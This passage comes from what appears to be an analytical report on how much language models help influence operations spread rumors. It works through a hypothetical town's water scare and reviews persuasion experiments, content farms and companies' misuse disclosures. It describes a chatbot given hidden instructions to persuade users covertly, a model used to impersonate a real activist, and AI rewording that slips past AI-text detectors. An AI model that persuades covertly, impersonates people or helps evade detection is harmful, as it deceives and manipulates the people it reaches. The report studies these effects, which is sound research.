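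Signing these petitions is an imperfect stand-in for spreading a falsehood, because they asked people to support a cause and the researchers did not set out to deceive anyone. It is still worrying for Eastmere that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition before, while signatures came mainly from people who had. If rumors work the same way, a false story could get the town's angriest residents talking without changing anyone's mind, and a test of belief would detect almost no effect.

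Researchers could measure actual sharing without releasing a false rumor by giving each resident an accurate notice about the water that contains a personal link, then counting how many other people open that link. This would measure the sharing of true claims only, and it would miss anything passed on by word of mouth.

### A long dialogue and a short rumor

The conversations in Costello and colleagues' experiments differ from rumors in several ways that affect persuasion. They typically lasted five to ten minutes. The model started from the participant's own account of their doubts and wrote between 820 and 2,580 words on average. In the first three experiments, it made about a dozen checkable claims relevant to the theory. A rumor may be 60 words long and cannot answer an objection. The gains of 12 to 23 points therefore probably overestimate what one reading of a short text would do to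 someone equally unsure.

Unlike claims from a chatbot that residents are paid to talk to, rumors come from neighbors they trust, and residents may hear the same one several times from different people. The named source can also come to seem more credible as people retell the rumor. *It happened to a friend of a friend* examines how people misreport where a rumor came from, for instance by crediting it to a friend of a friend who would know. Its experiments measure plausibility, willingness to share and the source people name when they retell the story. These outcomes would also suit a test in Eastmere.

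To pass a claim on, someone persuaded by a 2,000-word dialogue has to make the case again from memory, in a sentence or two, to a person who has not seen the evidence. A model that persuades people in dialogue may therefore not give them an argument they can repeat.

### Retelling chains

Psychologists use transmission chains to measure whether a claim survives retelling. Frederic Bartlett developed the method in 1932. The first participant reads a text, does an unrelated task so that the wording fades from memory, and writes down what they remember. The second participant reads only that version, and so on. *Does prestige bias influence the recall and transmission of COVID-19-related information?* describes a planned experiment with 16 chains of four people for each version of the text.

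For Eastmere, researchers would divide the story into elements, such as the color of the water, the name of the director and the core claim that he hid a failed test. Some chains would start from a model's text, some from a resident's and some from an accurate notice of the same length. After each retelling, coders who don't know which text the chain started from would mark the elements still present. The sample size would be the number of chains, not the number of people.

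If each retelling has a 0.9 probability of keeping the core claim, the claim survives four retellings with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. But a standard chain experiment requires every participant to retell the story. If only 30 percent would have chosen to, the probability that four people in a row pass on the claim is (0.9 × 0.3)⁴, or about 0.5 percent. A rumor can still spread by starting many such lines, but the chain result alone would greatly overstate its chances of spreading. Researchers therefore need to ask at every step whether the participant would have repeated the story unprompted.

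*From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) shows how much the two tests can differ. Acerbi ran 360 chains of three people with three short stories, each in a neutral version and a version with one more striking detail. He then asked 1,200 other people whether they would share the same stories online.

| Striking detail | Retold more fully than the neutral version | Shared more than the neutral version |
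|---|---|---|
| Something negative | Yes | Yes |
| A threat | Yes | No clear difference |
| Something disgusting | No clear difference | No, and less when anonymous |

The result for threats bears most directly on rumors, but it is uncertain. The odds of sharing were 26 percent higher for the threatening version when people shared anonymously and 18 percent higher when they shared with friends, but either difference could be due to chance, and there was only one story of each kind. Participants were generally reluctant to share. They would have shared about 27 percent of the stories anonymously and 18 percent with friends, which fits the idea that reputation restrains people. The advantage of negative content is better supported, since *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* also found that people retell negative emotional information, and information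 relevant to survival, better than other material.

#### Chains of language models

Long chains of models are inexpensive to run. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news story about library renovations through 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash in sequence, and repeated this 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the original 26 details survived, and the story shrank to about 50 words. Most of the details that disappeared were lost in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt were usually gone within a few steps, so a claim described as "likely" could end up stated as certain.

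Ghafouri and Ferrara began with ten texts about artificial sweeteners, written with different levels of certainty. As the texts were retold, all of them, including the very confident ones, drifted toward the same moderately confident tone, and strong emotion faded, especially moral anger. Human readers nevertheless rated the retold texts as more credible than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them. An evaluator who showed residents only a model's first draft could therefore underestimate how plausible the retold version would seem.

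A chain of models still doesn't closely reproduce how people in a town pass on a rumor. People's retellings favor negative material, whereas these models toned it down. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that models summarizing a story show many of the same preferences as people, so they may keep the bad news but state it less emotionally. The instructions also matter. Ghafouri and Ferrara told each model to pass on the important parts, which encourages shortening, while in an earlier experiment chains of models lengthened their messages. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that the drift depends on the instructions, the model and its size, and that biases too small to notice in one answer can build up over many. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), where models repeatedly translated a text, adding languages or models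 to the chain often increased the distortion.

Such chains are more informative about rumors that AI systems themselves relay, for example when residents ask a chatbot to summarize the town's Facebook group. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,090 rumors from six events on Twitter. Twelve of the models accepted more than 65 percent of the rumors. Models given truthful fragments could fill the gaps with their own connections, treat these as established and pass them on.

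People may do the same with the true story of the brown water and the director's house sale. Coders therefore have to record what each reteller keeps and adds, including the step at which a reteller first accuses the director.

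## What a model adds to human propagandists and content farms

The fifth premise is about what researchers call uplift, the result an operator gets with a model minus the result the same operator would get without it, given equal time and money. If people in Eastmere believe a model's story about the brown water and repeat it, the uplift may still be zero, because a hired writer might have produced an equally good story for the same money.

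Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of how people misused the company's Claude models, defines AI's contribution as how much more harm those people caused with AI than without it. This definition does not require time and money to be the same in both cases. An operator who starts using a model and also triples the staff will probably do more harm, but little of the increase may be due to the model.

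### Five kinds of uplift

A model could help an operator in at least five ways, and a gain in one does not imply a gain in another.

| Kind of uplift | What it would mean in Eastmere |
|---|---|
| Quality | Each text convinces more residents |
| Volume | The operator gets more usable texts in a month |
| Breadth | The operator can cover more subjects, languages and audiences |
| Cost | The same set of texts costs less |
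| Local knowledge | Residents more often take the writer for one of their own |

Suppose an operator has $2,000 a month and pays a writer $20 an hour. Working alone, the writer finishes one post an hour, so the budget buys 100 posts. If the operator spends $200 of it on a model, the remaining $1,800 pays for 90 hours of the writer's time. If the writer can check and correct six of the model's drafts an hour, the operator gets 540 posts. That is 440 more posts a month, even if residents find the two kinds equally convincing. An operator who needs only 100 posts would spend about $533, saving almost three-quarters of the budget.

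Posting more convinces more people only if it brings in more readings. Suppose 50 residents read each post and one reader in 50 comes to believe the claim. Then 100 posts a month convince 100 people, and 540 posts convince 540. But if the operator's accounts attract only 5,000 readings a month however often they post, the operator convinces 100 people either way. An evaluator therefore can't estimate harm from a gain in volume without knowing whether the operator was limited by the number of posts it could produce or by the size of its audience.

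### GPT-3 against real propaganda

Researchers have measured quality most directly by comparing a model's text with real propaganda. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that journalists and researchers had linked to Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing its main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. They kept three GPT-3 articles per original, 18 in all, and surveyed 8,221 Americans. This experiment, the one Stanford HAI described, dates from December 2021, when GPT-3 was OpenAI's leading model.

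| What people had read | Share who agreed with the article's thesis |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, after a person improved the prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles, with the improved prompt | 52.7% |

Without human help, GPT-3 did 3.9 points worse than the propagandists. A little human work removed most of that gap, and the remaining differences of one or two points could be due to chance. The improvement in quality was therefore about zero.

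The last row is too favorable to the model because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey answers themselves to pick the best article on each subject, which an operator without a survey could not do. The top score also partly reflects luck. If three articles were equally persuasive and 400 people read each, the highest score would typically be about 2 points above the average of the three. The comparison also included only one article per subject from the propagandists, and an editor choosing among three human drafts might have gained something too.

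The human articles also set a fairly low standard. They contained typos and grammatical errors. Only 38.7 percent of readers found them trustworthy, and 52.4 percent thought them well written. GPT-3's articles did at least as well on both measures. GPT-3 worked from a thesis supplied by a person, so it did the writing without deciding what to argue. Nobody recorded how long either kind of article took to produce, so the experiment gives no figure for volume or cost.

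The finding that a model can match this kind of propaganda still holds. But the topics were drone strikes, sanctions, the war in Syria and the US border wall, so the experiment provides little evidence about writing that requires knowledge of Eastmere.

### DC Weekly before and after AI

Wack and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site that adopted AI partway through its operation. The switch offers a rare view of how AI affects volume and breadth in practice. The site's operators mixed invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, with a steady supply of ordinary news that made the site look real. One false story, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, reached tens of thousands of social media users, and members of the US Congress repeated it.

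Until September 20, 2023, the operators copied the ordinary news word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. They changed little except the name of the source. From that date, they had an OpenAI model rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers dated the change by notes from the model that were accidentally left in some articles. In other notes, the model had scored source articles for importance, so the operators probably also used it to help choose stories.

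Wack and colleagues collected nearly everything on the site before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, and analyzed the 22,889 articles from April to November. They report three main results:

- The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the change.
- A measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45.
- In a survey of 880 Americans, articles from after the change were about as persuasive and credible as earlier ones.

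On their face, these results mean that AI brought a large gain in volume and breadth at no cost in quality. Each needs checking.

#### Volume

Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the change. Wack and colleagues sensibly compared the AI period with the busier months before the drop, since the quiet months would have made the increase look even larger. But the drop suggests that something else was changing inside the operation. If its backers had decided to expand it, they might have added staff or money at the same time as they bought the AI tools, and the expansion would then explain much of the increase. The researchers say they cannot rule out other internal changes. They also had no similar site that went without AI over the same months, which would have helped separate the effect of the tools from that of other changes.

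AI probably increased output by letting the operators use new sources, since copying an article takes even less work than having a model rewrite it. The earlier sources offered a limited number of stories on a limited range of subjects. A model could translate Russian articles and give mainstream American ones the slant the operators wanted, so they could now use material that had been unsuitable for copying. If this explanation is right, the change of sources was part of how AI raised output, not simply a rival explanation for the increase. But some of the new articles might have been usable without rewriting, and the data cannot show how many.

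#### Breadth

The diversity figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used a statistical model that sorts each article's words into 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. With natural logarithms, an article entirely about crime scores 0, and one divided evenly between crime and Ukraine scores about 0.69. The researchers averaged the scores of all articles in each period. A site that published 28 articles, each entirely about a different one of the 28 topics, would average 0 despite its diversity. The rise from 0.29 to 0.45 therefore means that the typical article mixed more topics, which doesn't imply that the site covered more of them.

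A second analysis only partly supports the claim of greater breadth. The researchers had another model score how strongly each article concerned certain subjects, then compared June with October. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, but fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. The site's coverage clearly changed, but it did not necessarily span a wider range of subjects.

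The war in Gaza began on October 7, less than three weeks after the site adopted AI, and would have increased coverage of violence on any news site. After the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, guns and crime still appeared more often. The switch to Fox News might explain the remaining increase. The strongest evidence of breadth is that the operators began using sources in another language and with another political slant.

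#### Persuasiveness

For the survey, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, which kept the subject roughly constant. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. This does not prove the two sets were equally persuasive, since a small or noisy study can miss a real difference. To show equality, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is probably smaller.

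The published ratings of the site's credibility differed by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale (P = 0.513), which implies that the true difference is probably no more than about 5 points either way. That range reflects variation among readers, but not the possibility that a different set of ten articles would have done better or worse.

DC Weekly had also stolen the older articles from human journalists and commentators elsewhere, so the survey compared AI rewriting with stolen text, not with the work of a paid propagandist. In both periods, most of these articles were background for the invented stories, which the operators seem to have written much more carefully. The study is good evidence that a model helped one operation keep its site convincing, but it doesn't show whether a model would have improved the yacht story.

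### Repetition without copying

A content farm can also make a claim seem widely held by posting it from many accounts. The easiest way is to use the same text each time, but readers notice identical posts and platforms can filter them out. A model can reword the text for each account.

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether rewording a repeated message makes it more persuasive. They used ChatGPT to reword posts that many accounts had copied during two American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and one spreading a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, some people saw ten posts, seven of which repeated a message word for word, others saw seven reworded versions, and a control group saw neither.

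People who saw the reworded posts gave higher estimates than the control group of how much of the public agreed with the campaign's broad claim. The estimated increase was 1.73 points for reworded posts and 1.20 for identical ones, and only the first was statistically significant. The difference between the two was 0.53 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.96 to 2.02, so the experiment does not show which works better. Neither kind of repetition detectably changed belief across the whole sample.

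Identical posts made people less willing to share the message than the control group was to share its posts, while reworded posts did not. The direct comparison between identical and reworded posts was again inconclusive.

The more convincing advantage is avoiding detection. Dash and colleagues ran five tools for spotting AI-written text on the election posts. The best averaged about 64 percent accuracy across copied and reworded posts, where guessing would give 50, and one tool caught fewer than 5 percent of the reworded ones. Rewording also increased vocabulary variety by 44 percent, which should make duplicates harder for a platform to find, although the researchers did not test any platform's own filters.

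People at content farms were rewording posts before language models existed. The experiment had no human rewording to compare with the model's, so it does not show whether the model does it better. A model clearly reduces the work of producing a hundred versions of a post.

### Against debaters and canvassers

Newer evidence on quality comes from conversations, where models are now more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders, including ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers. The four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human.

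In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy. In the experiments with debaters, the models moved attitudes about 14 points more on a 100-point scale than a conversation about something neutral did.

| Compared with | Lead of the unrestricted AI, in points |
|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
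| AI held to human speed and length | 4.2 |

The debaters still lost, even though they were competing for prize money and their coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at important moments. An earlier, weaker model, Llama 3.1 405B, had been roughly level with experienced debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, it won 51.2 percent of its debates against 20 of them and ranked sixth out of 21 on average score. Raters in that study judged who had debated better, not whether they had changed their own minds, so the newer models' larger advantage may partly reflect a different measure.

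The last row of the table matters most for rumors. Without limits, the models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited them to about 55 words and delayed their replies by about a minute and a half, the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. As in *The Levers*, more claims went with more persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. In this study, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders.

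The restriction changed both length and speed, so it is unclear which mattered more. Either way, the model's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver, and a 60-word rumor has room for little. A model that beats a champion debater in a 14-minute exchange may therefore write a one-paragraph story no better than a competent person.

The fourth experiment measured real donations. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £820,000 for the charity. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence per person more than a neutral conversation did, and the model raised 21.3 pence more. By these estimates the model was more than three times as effective, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The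 difference of 14.7 pence is better established. The canvassers were also typing to strangers rather than talking to them face to face.

These comparisons set a conversation with a model against a conversation with a canvasser, without matching their costs. At £140 an hour, a ten-minute exchange with a canvasser cost about £23. For that sum, an operator could presumably have bought many more conversations with a model, so the model's lead would be far larger at equal cost.

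When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the policy experiments five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is reassuring about lasting changes of opinion, but less reassuring about a false story that people only have to believe until a town meeting later that week.

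### What operators have gained in practice

Companies that run models can see what operators ask for, and they published many cases in 2025 and 2026. They often rate an operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider public exposure. The table combines cases from Anthropic and from two 2026 OpenAI publications, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*.

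| Operation | What operators used the model for | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices | Batches of 50 posts that looked spontaneous | One |
| Posts from China blaming data centers for higher US electricity bills | Short comments and images | One |
| A commercial platform for influencing voters in Malaysia | Targeting all 222 constituencies and running about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
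| About 70 fake news sites run from France | At least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages | Two |
| False news for rural supporters of a Bangladeshi party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three |
| The Russian network Rybar | Translations and social media posts | Three |
| A pro-Russian radio station in the Central African Republic | News scripts, staff contracts and scoring employees' articles | Four |

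A model clearly lets propagandists produce more stories for more audiences. One person in Bangladesh used an automated program and 29 Claude accounts to produce all of that operation's stories. The operator in France targeted audiences on six continents and had the model rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants. Either operation would have needed a staff to do this work by hand.

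Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and that it reached the most people where state media distributed it. The Central African station had been on the air since 2017, well before anyone could have used Claude to write its scripts.

The clearest comparison comes from Rybar. An operator there had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six accounts on X published one each. The most popular post got over 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the text. Follower counts do not fully explain the gap, since views differed by a factor of about 2,600 and followers by a factor of about 700, but posts from one batch are unlikely to have varied enough in quality to produce it.

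The cases from Kenya and the United States come closest to live grievances, because both concerned electricity prices that people were already worried about. Both stayed in Category One. In Kenya, the operator decided on the message before using the model, which added only quantity and a natural tone. In the United States case, operators in China linked their posts to genuine news reports about electricity auctions, but most of the posts got little or no response. Choosing a subject that people cared about was evidently not enough to draw attention to accounts that nobody followed. Two failures are too few to show that such attempts usually fail, however. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the debate over data centers.

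The Breakout Scale is also a rough measure. The Bangladeshi operation reached Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. An operation promoting an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina reached Category Four because regional news sites published some of its articles, although its typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions. Neither rating measures how many people believed the content.

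#### Doing without the model

One case comes close to a natural test of uplift. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The model refused. Weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operation had gone ahead anyway, so ChatGPT's planning help was not essential.

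AI may still have added something to the campaign. OpenAI found signs that the wider Chinese effort used open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The posts that investigators could find did badly, with single-digit views on YouTube and at most 108 views for any image on the art site Pixiv, but these results don't show what a better plan would have achieved.

#### Staff and money

Little data on cost is available. Wack and colleagues could not find out what DC Weekly spent before or after it adopted AI, so we don't know whether the best-documented switch to AI saved money. Staffing offers a rough comparison. Hundreds of people worked on the Russian campaign around the 2016 US election, before language models could do the writing. The Chinese effort, which uses language models, employs at least hundreds of people and runs thousands of fake accounts. The two operations differ too much in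 size and purpose for these numbers to measure uplift, but a large operation evidently still employs many people when it uses language models.

Some of that work happens offline. A Rybar operator used ChatGPT to edit proposals for interference in African politics. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, and one included a network of local agents and large public events. If writing accounts for a tenth of such a budget, a model that writes for free saves at most a tenth of it. Writing was probably a much larger share of the work for the lone operator in Bangladesh, so the proportional saving was probably larger too.

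#### What disclosures miss

These accounts are better evidence of what operators ask models to do than of how well the most successful operators perform. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, not typical ones, and stopped some operations before they could build an audience. Once an operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer track the content and has to rely on outside research. The disclosures also leave out most use of open-weight models, and a covert operation that works well may never be discovered.

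Leaks can fill some of the gap but are hard to check. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* describes documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy that researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained in 2025. The documents describe AI personas that adapt their messages to particular audiences in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Axios could not verify the documents, and GoLaxy denied the claims.

### Local writers with and without a model

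None of these studies measures the uplift that matters most for Eastmere. Measuring it would take an experiment in which researchers randomly give a model to some writers and not others, then have residents judge the writing. Half the writers would be residents and half outsiders. All would get the same briefing, four hours and the same total budget, which would include the price of the model for those who use it. For ethical reasons, they would write accurate notices about the water instead of rumors.

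The results might look like this, with residents' ratings of how convincing and local the texts are on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Writers | Rating without model | Rating with model | Texts without model | Texts with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 40 | 52 | 4 | 20 |
| Residents | 56 | 58 | 4 | 20 |

In this invented case, the model raises the quality of outsiders' rumors by 12 points, which brings them close to those of residents working alone. It raises the quality of residents' rumors by only 2 points, but both groups write five times as much with it. An evaluator would report a large uplift in quality after testing only outsiders and almost none after testing only residents.

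The sample size is the number of writers, not texts, because texts by one person tend to resemble each other. With 30 writers in each of the four groups, and a standard deviation of 10 points between writers, the margin of error on each uplift would be about 5 points. A study of this size could establish the outsiders' gain of 12 points but not the residents' gain of 2. Researchers would also have to stop the unaided writers from secretly using a model. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for this reason, and writers in Eastmere might have to work in a supervised room.

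Most studies so far have compared models with human writers who are easier to match. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) note that earlier studies of political messages took their human texts from non-experts on crowdsourcing sites, whose work can be poor, so they collected messages from professional political consultants instead. The human texts in the DisElect experiments came from a research team. Even the real propagandists in the GPT-3 experiment were foreigners writing for Americans.

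A hired resident is harder for a model to outperform than any of them. The resident already knows what people call the housing estate, which explanations for the water are going around, and which of them the neighbors have stopped believing. A model can get some of this from a briefing, but someone has to write it. The resident may also be able to tell the story in person to people who have known them for years. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only persuaders who were strangers to their audience, and they warn that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom an audience knows and trusts.

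An operator can try to exploit that trust through impersonation. In an operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, operators had Claude study about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and imitate him in live conversations with his contacts, apparently without their knowledge. Impersonating someone is a different ability from writing a good rumor, and a test that shows residents anonymous texts would not measure it.

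Residents are also hard to hire. Most would refuse to deceive their neighbors, and any of them might warn the town or go to the police. Finding a willing one could take weeks, and the water may be clear by then. A fair comparison at equal time and money has to include the search, the wages, the risk of exposure and the better text a resident would probably write. An operator who already has a willing ally in Eastmere may gain little from a model except more posts, but one who knows nobody there may have no realistic human alternative.

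## How far laboratory ratings predict real spread

Most tests end with a rating, such as a plausibility score from 0 to 100. Treating a high score as a forecast relies on the sixth premise, that a rumor that scores well in a test will also spread in the outside world.

Ratings can rank stories correctly even when they can't predict how many people each story will reach. Suppose residents of Eastmere give three false stories about the water average scores of 70, 60 and 50, and the stories then reach 900, 300 and 100 people. The scores put the stories in the right order, but nobody could work out the audience sizes from them. If survey conditions add 20 points to every score, the order stays the same. The order can change only if the conditions raise some scores more than others, for example by making people read a dull story to the end.

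### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best direct comparison between a survey and ordinary life is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla. They built a chatbot with most features of a commercial assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

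For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to argue briefly, and only when a conversation already touched on a subject like jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. During the final survey, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about an unrelated subject.

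| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot's covert message about basic income, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 percent never saw it.

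Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Adjusting for this gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people who heard one, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The open conversation was roughly ten times as effective overall, so missing exposure accounts for a factor of about two, and a weaker effect on the people reached accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

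Several things could explain the weaker covert effect. The covert arguments were short asides in conversations about something else, and people had often heard them days or weeks before the final survey, whereas people in the open conversation answered questions as soon as it ended. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening within a week. The effect seems to fade with time, but people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others.

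Poor instructions are a less likely cause. In an earlier part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had similar hidden instructions to present social media favorably. Participants' attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and most of the change remained three weeks later.

#### What this means for rumors

A 54-word aside is about as long as a short rumor, so the covert result probably predicts the effect of one passing exposure better than the open conversation does. But the experiment differs from a rumor in ways that could matter a lot. Few people think about basic income in a given week, while people in Eastmere talk about their water every day, so an operator would not have to wait for the subject to come up. The experiment also measured support for a policy people already had views on, not belief in a new claim. And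 the effect ended with each user, whereas a rumor that persuades few of its first readers can still reach a whole town if those few repeat it.

The results also hint that the most persuasive message in a survey may not be the most persuasive in ordinary use. In the open conversations, arguments against basic income moved its supporters more than arguments for it moved its opponents (0.42 versus 0.22 standard deviations). In the covert condition, the order was reversed (0.022 versus 0.057), perhaps partly because the chatbot could slip in an argument for basic income more easily than one against it. However, the covert difference is small enough to be chance, and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

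The experiment shows that a survey can overstate an effect about tenfold in the same population, but not that a rumor fitted to a live grievance would fail.

### What a plausibility rating leaves out

#### Attention

Survey participants read a text because researchers ask them to. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under enforced exposure. The UK AI Security Institute similarly says of its own results that it is unclear to what extent people would hold long, information-dense conversations with a model outside a survey. The DC Weekly survey has the same limitation because its participants had agreed to read the articles it compared.

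Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Nearly everyone can drop out at the first step. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections had chatbots text voters, and 1.7 percent of those targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent continued the conversation for an hour or more. If 15 percent did, and the conversations changed the minds of 21 percent of them, the campaign would have won over about 5 of every 10,000 voters it targeted.

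There is good reason not to apply the figures for chatbots to rumors, since a rumor takes seconds to read and needs no answer, and people who want to know why their water is brown may go looking for one. But the rating still leaves out how many residents would stop to read. Suppose 70 percent of readers believe a careful account of corroded pipes but only 5 percent of residents would stop to read it, while 50 percent believe a story about a hidden test and 30 percent would stop. The first convinces 3.5 percent of residents and the second 15 percent, although the first has the higher score. An evaluator could detect this by placing accurate notices in an imitation of the town's Facebook group and recording which ones residents open.

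#### Guesses about the purpose

People in a study often guess what the researchers hope to find, and some adjust their answers to fit. In the eight-week experiment, participants rated how much their chatbot was trying to persuade them. Ratings for the openly persuasive chatbot were 1.55 standard deviations higher than those for a chatbot discussing a neutral subject. The corresponding difference for the covert chatbot was 0.13. Participants in the open conversation also answered the same questions about basic income immediately before and after it, so they almost certainly knew its purpose. Some of the 21 points may come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

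The best answer to this objection comes from results that required participants to give something up. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of the study with debaters and canvassers, measured donations of real money, which people are unlikely to give up just to please a researcher. Calling a rumor plausible requires no comparable sacrifice.

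Residents who guess the study's purpose may also give rumors lower ratings, because being asked how believable a story is can suggest that it is false. Mixing the rumor with true and false claims about other local matters would make the purpose harder to guess and would show how residents rate ordinary local news.

#### Paid panels

Many studies recruit from websites where people regularly take paid surveys. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested open conversations about basic income on 1,000 people from one such site, Prolific. The effect was 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another, compared with 0.36 among the registered voters. Recruitment may not explain the whole difference, because by then the voters had answered a question about basic income every week for months, which may have made their opinions firmer. Still, a result from a paid panel could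 plausibly be twice as large as one from a broader population.

Panels are adequate for comparing texts if panelists differ from the real audience only in being easier to persuade. That holds for national subjects but not for Eastmere, because people elsewhere don't have the grievance and can't tell whether the writer knows the town.

Recruiting residents is hard. The researchers sent invitations to 4.97 million voters, and 4,423 enrolled, or about 9 in every 10,000. At that rate, a town with 20,000 adults would supply 18 participants. A ten-minute survey would recruit a much larger share than a study lasting months, but the people who answered would probably still differ from other residents. In the eight-week experiment, 84 percent of those who completed the final survey had voted in 2024, compared with 72 percent of all registered voters in the three states.

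#### The person who passes it on

A survey usually shows a text with no author or an invented one. In a town, the same text might come from a sister, a doctor or a neighbor known for odd beliefs. Social media data suggest that the source matters a lot for how far a rumor spreads. *ElectionRumors2022* (Schafer, Duskin and colleagues, 2024) reports that on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm campaign, the 1 percent of users whose posts about election rumors were shared most received 84 percent of the retweets.

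Leaving out the source is reasonable if the test is meant to measure only what the model contributes, since the model doesn't supply the sister who passes the rumor on. The rating can then be a good measure of writing, but it is not a forecast of spread, which also depends on network position and manipulation, two of the ten factors described earlier. The source may also affect some stories more than others. For example, a claim about a secret test needs a source who could have known about it, but a report that the water smells could come from anyone.

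#### Competing news and corrections

Participants normally rate a rumor before hearing anything against it, but in Eastmere the water company might publish its test results the same afternoon. This could matter a lot, because in experiments by Costello and colleagues a detailed correction more than reversed the model's effect.

Outside the laboratory, though, corrections may be scarce or late. Schafer and colleagues note that fact-checks are rare among the rumor posts they collected. The number of posts fell to less than a fifth of its Election Day peak within about 24 hours, so a correction published the next day would have missed most of the activity. A test can account for this by showing some residents an accurate correction after a delay and asking them about the rumor later. Stories that are easy to disprove should then lose more credibility than vague ones.

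#### Calm participants

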